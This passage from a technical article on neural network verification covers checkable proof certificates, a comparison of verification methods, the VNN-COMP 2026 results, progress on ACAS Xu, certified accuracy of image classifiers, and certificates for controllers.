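The shorter proofs take 66% to 88% less time to check, but verification takes 2% to 24% longer. The savings matter most for the image classifier, whose original proofs took longer to check than to find. Most of the improvement comes from deleting unused lemmas. On ACAS Xu, this step alone prevented all the memory failures and raised the number of solved problems from 123 to 151, although another 29 then exceeded the five-hour limit. In VNN-COMP, three tools that didn't have to provide proofs solved every ACAS Xu problem with a limit of under two minutes per problem.

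In 2025, NeuralSAT's developers also published a method for generating and checking proofs. Kaulen and colleagues cite it as part of a growing line of research.

### Who checks the checker

A proof checker can contain bugs too, and it can make rounding errors if it uses floating-point numbers. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proposes storing all multipliers as fractions and checking them with exact arithmetic. The solver that finds the multipliers may still round internally, because a wrong certificate simply fails the check. For each contradiction, the checker makes three tests:

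1. No multiplier is negative.
2. All the variables cancel exactly.
3. The remaining constant on the right is negative.

The same idea covers bounds that a verifier derives along the way. A proof that c·v ≤ t follows from earlier constraints consists of multipliers, and the constraints scaled by them must add up to exactly c·v on the left and at most t on the right. A verifier can therefore export each tightened bound with its multipliers and use the bound in later steps.

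Exact fractions can become long, so Gokavarapu also simplifies each inequality by clearing denominators and dividing out common factors. For example, 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 ≤ 1 becomes x1 + x2 ≤ 2. A contradiction among constraints with d variables can be proven with at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers. For an ACAS Xu network with five inputs, 300 pre-activations, 300 neuron outputs and five scores, the limit is 611 multipliers per leaf, though the number of leaves can still grow exponentially.

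A checker that uses exact arithmetic can still contain programming errors. Desmartin and colleagues therefore wrote a checker for Marabou's proofs in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved the checker correct. Isac and colleagues list support for lemmas about tightened bounds as future work for this checker. The proofs it checks concern the real-valued network in exact arithmetic, but the deployed program rounds, so a user still needs a bound on the program's rounding error and enough slack to cover it.

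Most leading verifiers don't produce checkable proofs yet. Isac and colleagues count only a handful of attempts, and their own method doesn't cover abstract interpretation, which includes interval and zonotope bounds. The 2025 competition report describes α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, CORA, nnenum and NNV without mentioning any proofs that a separate program could check. The refutation of "score 1 ≥ 1.6" suggests that linear bounds fit the same proof format, but the verifier would have to justify the line it draws for every unstable neuron in every subproblem, and some searches have more than a billion subproblems. The VNN-COMP organisers' longer-term goals include making proofs compulsory.

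## What verifiers have proven, and at what cost

Marabou can back its answers with proofs that a separate program checks, such as the one that Desmartin, Isac and colleagues present in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. α,β-CROWN is far faster but, going by its published descriptions, produces no such proofs. Each family of methods gives up something of this kind, as the comparison shows:

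| Method | Questions it accepts | Activations | Complete | Worst-case cost | Largest networks | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full first-order logic | any sentence of linear arithmetic | piecewise linear | yes | automata of doubly exponential size | small worked examples | none |
| SMT solvers | counterexample queries | mainly piecewise linear | yes | exponential | about 1,750 neurons | yes, from Marabou |
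| Mixed-integer solvers | counterexample queries, exact maxima | piecewise linear | yes | exponential | 500 neurons in full, 16,000 in part | not in use |
| Relaxation alone | counterexample queries, but it can only prove | almost any | no | polynomial | over a million parameters | possible, rarely produced |
| Branch and bound | counterexample queries | almost any | yes, for ReLU | exponential | 138 million parameters | from NeuralSAT |

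Only the first row covers requirements such as surjectivity, which have a "there is" after a "for all". Published work on these requirements consists mostly of theorems. The requirements in the other rows need only a query that checks whether a suitable input exists. These include monotonicity and fairness, which can be checked by putting two copies of the network in one query.

The methods in three rows have an exponential worst case, but their performance in practice differs greatly, depending on how many subproblems each processes per second and how many it avoids. The rows also overlap, since NeuralSAT is an SMT solver that bounds its branches by propagation, and α,β-CROWN uses a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks.

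A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. VGGNet-16, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. Its 18 requirements allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them, and α,β-CROWN proved every requirement in 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues. In the same competition, the controller benchmark LSNC-ReLU used a network with 275 parameters and six inputs, and only two of the thirteen tools proved any of its requirements. These requirements had to hold over a much larger part of the input space than those for VGGNet-16.

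### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP 2026 provides the most recent comparison on equal terms. The organisers presented its results in Lisbon on 24 July. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, and these were the nine best tools:

| Tool | Score, out of 2,400 | Problems solved | Proven | Violated | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
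| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

The winner solved 94% of the problems. Each team picked one of three rented machines that cost the same. One has 64 virtual processors and no graphics card, and the other two have fewer processors but include a graphics card. The time limits add up to 132 hours, an average of a little over two minutes per problem. Speed doesn't affect the score as long as the answer arrives within the time limit.

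As in earlier years, verifiers earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN answered all 60 problems but got one wrong, and scored 440 points. Vibecheck answered 53, all correctly, and won the benchmark with 530.

The organisers then divide a tool's points on each benchmark by the best tool's points and multiply by 100. Every benchmark therefore counts equally, whether it has 12 problems, like the control benchmark cersyve, or 1,080, like safeNLP. A score of 100 means only that no other tool earned more points. On a traffic sign benchmark, α,β-CROWN received 100 for solving 36 of 45 problems.

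Penalties also decided third place. NeuralSAT solved 89% of safeNLP but incurred 86 penalties there, so its score for that benchmark was zero. Without penalties it would have overtaken PyRAT.

Kaulen and colleagues ran the 2025 edition with the same choice of machines and scoring, on 16 regular benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. Total scores from the two years are not comparable because the number of benchmarks grew by half.

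Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, was a new verifier that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. It combines techniques from most rows of the comparison, including bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer programming. It received no penalties, which is impressive but means only that no other tool refuted its answers. Certificates would be particularly valuable for Vibecheck because people did not write its code line by line.

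Konstantin Kaulen built SuperSimple as a baseline that searches for a counterexample by gradient attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits. It found 1,007 violations, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. So a gradient attack is enough to find most violations, but proofs usually need more than a relaxation. Part of the gap may come from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

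The gap between SuperSimple and the winner varies greatly by benchmark. On a malware classifier, SuperSimple proved 120 requirements and the winner proved 121. On two benchmarks with larger image classifiers, SuperSimple proved none, while the winner proved 127 and 139.

### What the ranking can't show

Those two zeros partly reflect how the benchmarks were made. The benchmarks exclude every image that plain CROWN could verify and keep only a small share with known counterexamples. The solved percentages therefore apply to the harder images that remain, and would differ on ordinary test images.

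The ReluSplitter benchmark makes proofs harder by rewriting a network into an equivalent one with more unstable neurons. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 of its problems. When a benchmark leaves out problems with known counterexamples, false proofs are hard to notice. ACT, another entrant, reported proofs for all 200 requirements on vision transformers (which are not ReLU networks), while α,β-CROWN proved 123. Nobody refuted ACT's transformer proofs, but ACT incurred ten penalties on other benchmarks, and the transformer benchmark's proposers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers.

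The scoring can give credit for contradictory answers. Since 2026, a counterexample that misses the output condition by at most 0.0001 earns full points, but it no longer overturns another tool's proof. On a cruise control benchmark with 50 problems, α,β-CROWN got credit for 34 proofs and Vibecheck for 17 violations. These add up to 51, so at least one requirement was counted as both proven and violated.

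Tuning also influences the results. Developers supply the settings for their own tools, and many adjust them for each benchmark. NNV uses different analyses for different benchmarks, while NeuralSAT's developers say that their tool needs no tuning. An engineer with a new network has no expert settings to use. The organisers list less tuning among their ideas for future editions. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed at least seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, one of them with collaborators. Other teams proposed some too, and a benchmark tends to contain problems that its proposer has thought about.

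A verifier's total score also depends on how many benchmarks it enters. Bright, which is still under development, entered only 11 and finished seventh. On those 11 it scored 1,000 points, slightly more than PyRAT, which finished third overall. Someone with a plain convolutional ReLU network might prefer Bright. Agate came last with zero points, mainly because a last-minute bug invalidated its counterexamples.

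Marabou did not enter the competition in 2025 or 2026, although its team contributed a benchmark. We therefore can't use the results to judge how Marabou, the best-known producer of certificates, now compares with the winners.

A study from Leiden University, *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, measures what each verifier adds to a group of verifiers. (NNV here means neural network verification, not the tool of that name.) One measure is the marginal contribution, how much the group would lose without a given verifier. Another is the Shapley value, the average gain from adding the verifier, taken over every possible order of assembling the group.

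For example, suppose two verifiers solve the same 80 problems, and each also solves 10 that the other doesn't. Each solves 90 alone, and together they solve 100. Each has a marginal contribution of 10 and a Shapley value of 50, the average of the 90 problems it adds if it comes first and the 10 it adds if it comes second. A ranking would place them equal and not show the benefit of running both.

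The study found that the top verifiers complement each other strongly and that none consistently outperforms the others. The same was true in the 2022 competition. Among tools for fully connected networks, nnenum solved many problems that PeregriNN could not, and vice versa.

The 2026 results look more one-sided. α,β-CROWN had the best score, alone or tied, on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. But the totals don't show whether other verifiers still solve problems that it doesn't. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, for instance, α,β-CROWN solved 160 problems and Vibecheck solved 158, which may include some that α,β-CROWN missed. Running a second verifier on the problems the first leaves undecided is still sensible.

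### ACAS Xu: from days to seconds

The ACAS Xu networks have stayed the same since 2017, so they give the clearest record of progress. Reluplex needed about ten days of computation and still left five problems unsolved.

The competition now uses 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all of them, proving 139 and finding violations in the other 47. CORA missed two, and mid-ranked tools solved more than 90%.

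Property 1 limits the score of "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex took 110 hours to prove it for 41 networks. Judging by the order of the published running times, PyRAT proved it for all 45 networks in a little over a minute, taking less than three seconds on each.

Faster hardware explains some of this, but nnenum took between 1 and 78 seconds per network without a graphics processor. Splitting was essential, since SuperSimple, which used the same kind of bounds as the best tools, did not prove property 1 for any of the 45 networks.

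This progress is limited evidence because the networks are small and developers have had nine years to improve their tools on these same problems. ACAS Xu is now more useful as a minimum standard than as a way to tell the best verifiers apart. The 47 violations are also not all dangerous faults. Many may concern property 2, which the researchers later judged too strict.

### Certified accuracy of image classifiers

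For image classifiers, the usual summary is certified accuracy. It is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the label. Kaulen trained six convolutional networks for the 2026 competition and calls them state of the art. The training method mixes interval bounds with adversarial attacks. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

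| Data set and permitted change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
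| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. Images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 2/255 lets each value change by up to two steps, which most people would not notice. Even 8/255 is only about 3% of the range.

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the network in the table labels 83.5% of the images correctly, but the proofs cover only 66%. At 8/255, the gap between the two accuracy columns is nearly 22 points. Networks trained only for accuracy, which aren't in the table, label well over 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so training for proofs at 8/255 lowers ordinary accuracy by almost 40 points.

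The verifier, as well as the network, limits some of these numbers. At 2/255, certified accuracy is 60.28% for the wide network and 66.04% for the standard one. If every input that timed out were robust, those figures would rise to 74.61% and 72.62%, so nobody can currently tell which network is more robust. At 8/255 few inputs time out, so better verifiers could raise the figures only slightly.

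Across the six networks, 2,994 images reached the 1,000-second limit without an answer, using about 35 days of computation in total. The competition's benchmark takes ten images for each network, including six that α,β-CROWN had either needed more than 100 seconds to settle or failed to settle. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of these 60 problems and Vibecheck solved 33.

Verifiers have proven selected requirements for much larger classifiers such as VGGNet-16, but results on 18 chosen problems don't establish a certified accuracy.

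### Small boxes and whole state spaces

All these proofs about images concern tiny regions around photographs that someone has already labelled. In the MetaRoom benchmark, for example, the requirements concern a robot's camera that moves or turns slightly. Its proposers give the examples of a shift of 0.00001 metres (0.01 millimetres) and a turn of 0.00025 degrees. A real robot's camera routinely shifts further than that. The winning tools proved 93 of the 100 requirements.

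A deployed classifier will almost never receive an input inside one of the proven boxes, because even two photographs of the same object taken a second apart usually differ by more than 2/255 in at least one of their thousands of colour values. Each individual proof is therefore almost useless as a guarantee about future inputs.

Certified accuracy is more informative than a single proof. If the test images are a random sample of what the network will see, 66% certified accuracy on 10,000 images is a good estimate of the share of new images that would also pass, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. The estimate is statistical, although it rests on many proofs, and it fails when conditions in deployment differ from the test set. An operator could also run the verifier on each new image to check whether its label is stable under small changes. This would not show whether the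 label is correct, and some images would take too long to verify.

The objection is much weaker when a network has a few inputs with a physical meaning. ACAS Xu's requirements cover ranges of distances, angles and speeds that aren't centred on labelled examples. But the cersyve proposal groups ACAS Xu with the benchmarks that treat only part of the state space. Nothing has been proven about many of the encounters that fall between the regions of its ten properties.

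Control certificates can close that gap. A certificate is a function that separates states the controller can keep safe from the others, and cersyve represents it as a neural network. Within given state bounds, the verifier must prove that every state in the certified set satisfies the safety constraints and that a system starting in the set is still in it one step later.

The running example can illustrate this. Let x1 and x2 describe the state of a machine that is safe as long as neither exceeds 1. Use score 1, which is max(x1, x2), as the certificate, and let the certified set contain all states with s1 ≤ 1. At each step, the controller moves the machine from (x1, x2) to

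(0.9·x1, 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2).

The two requirements are then

- if s1(x1, x2) ≤ 1, then x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1;
- if s1(x1, x2) ≤ 1, then s1(0.9·x1, 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2) ≤ 1.

The first holds because score 1 is the larger coordinate. The second holds because 0.9·x1 can't exceed 1 if x1 doesn't, and neither can the average of two numbers that are both at most 1. So if the machine starts anywhere in the set, it is still in the set after one step. The same argument applies to each later step, so this single-step proof covers runs of any length.

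Each cersyve problem gives the verifier a network with the dynamics, constraints and control policy built in. The states have two to six dimensions, and the networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT solved all 12 problems, proving six certificates and refuting the other six. Each control task has one certificate from before fine-tuning and one from after, so successful fine-tuning would produce an even split.

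LSNC-ReLU concerns a related property, Lyapunov stability. If the value of a Lyapunov function falls at every step, like the height of a ball settling in a bowl, the system settles towards its resting state. The network represents a simulated quadrotor that moves in two dimensions, and each problem covers a random ring of states between two values of the function. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved 68 requirements and refuted 12. The rings don't necessarily cover the whole region, but the same method can cover it, as Clip-and-Verify showed for a two-dimensional quadrotor.

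Verifiers have proven properties over a whole operating region, but only for small networks with few inputs. These proofs also depend on a model of the physical system, which in LSNC-ReLU is itself a neural network trained to imitate the quadrotor's equations. The proof is exact for this learned model. It applies to the equations only if someone also bounds the difference between the two, and to a real aircraft only if the equations also describe the aircraft well enough.
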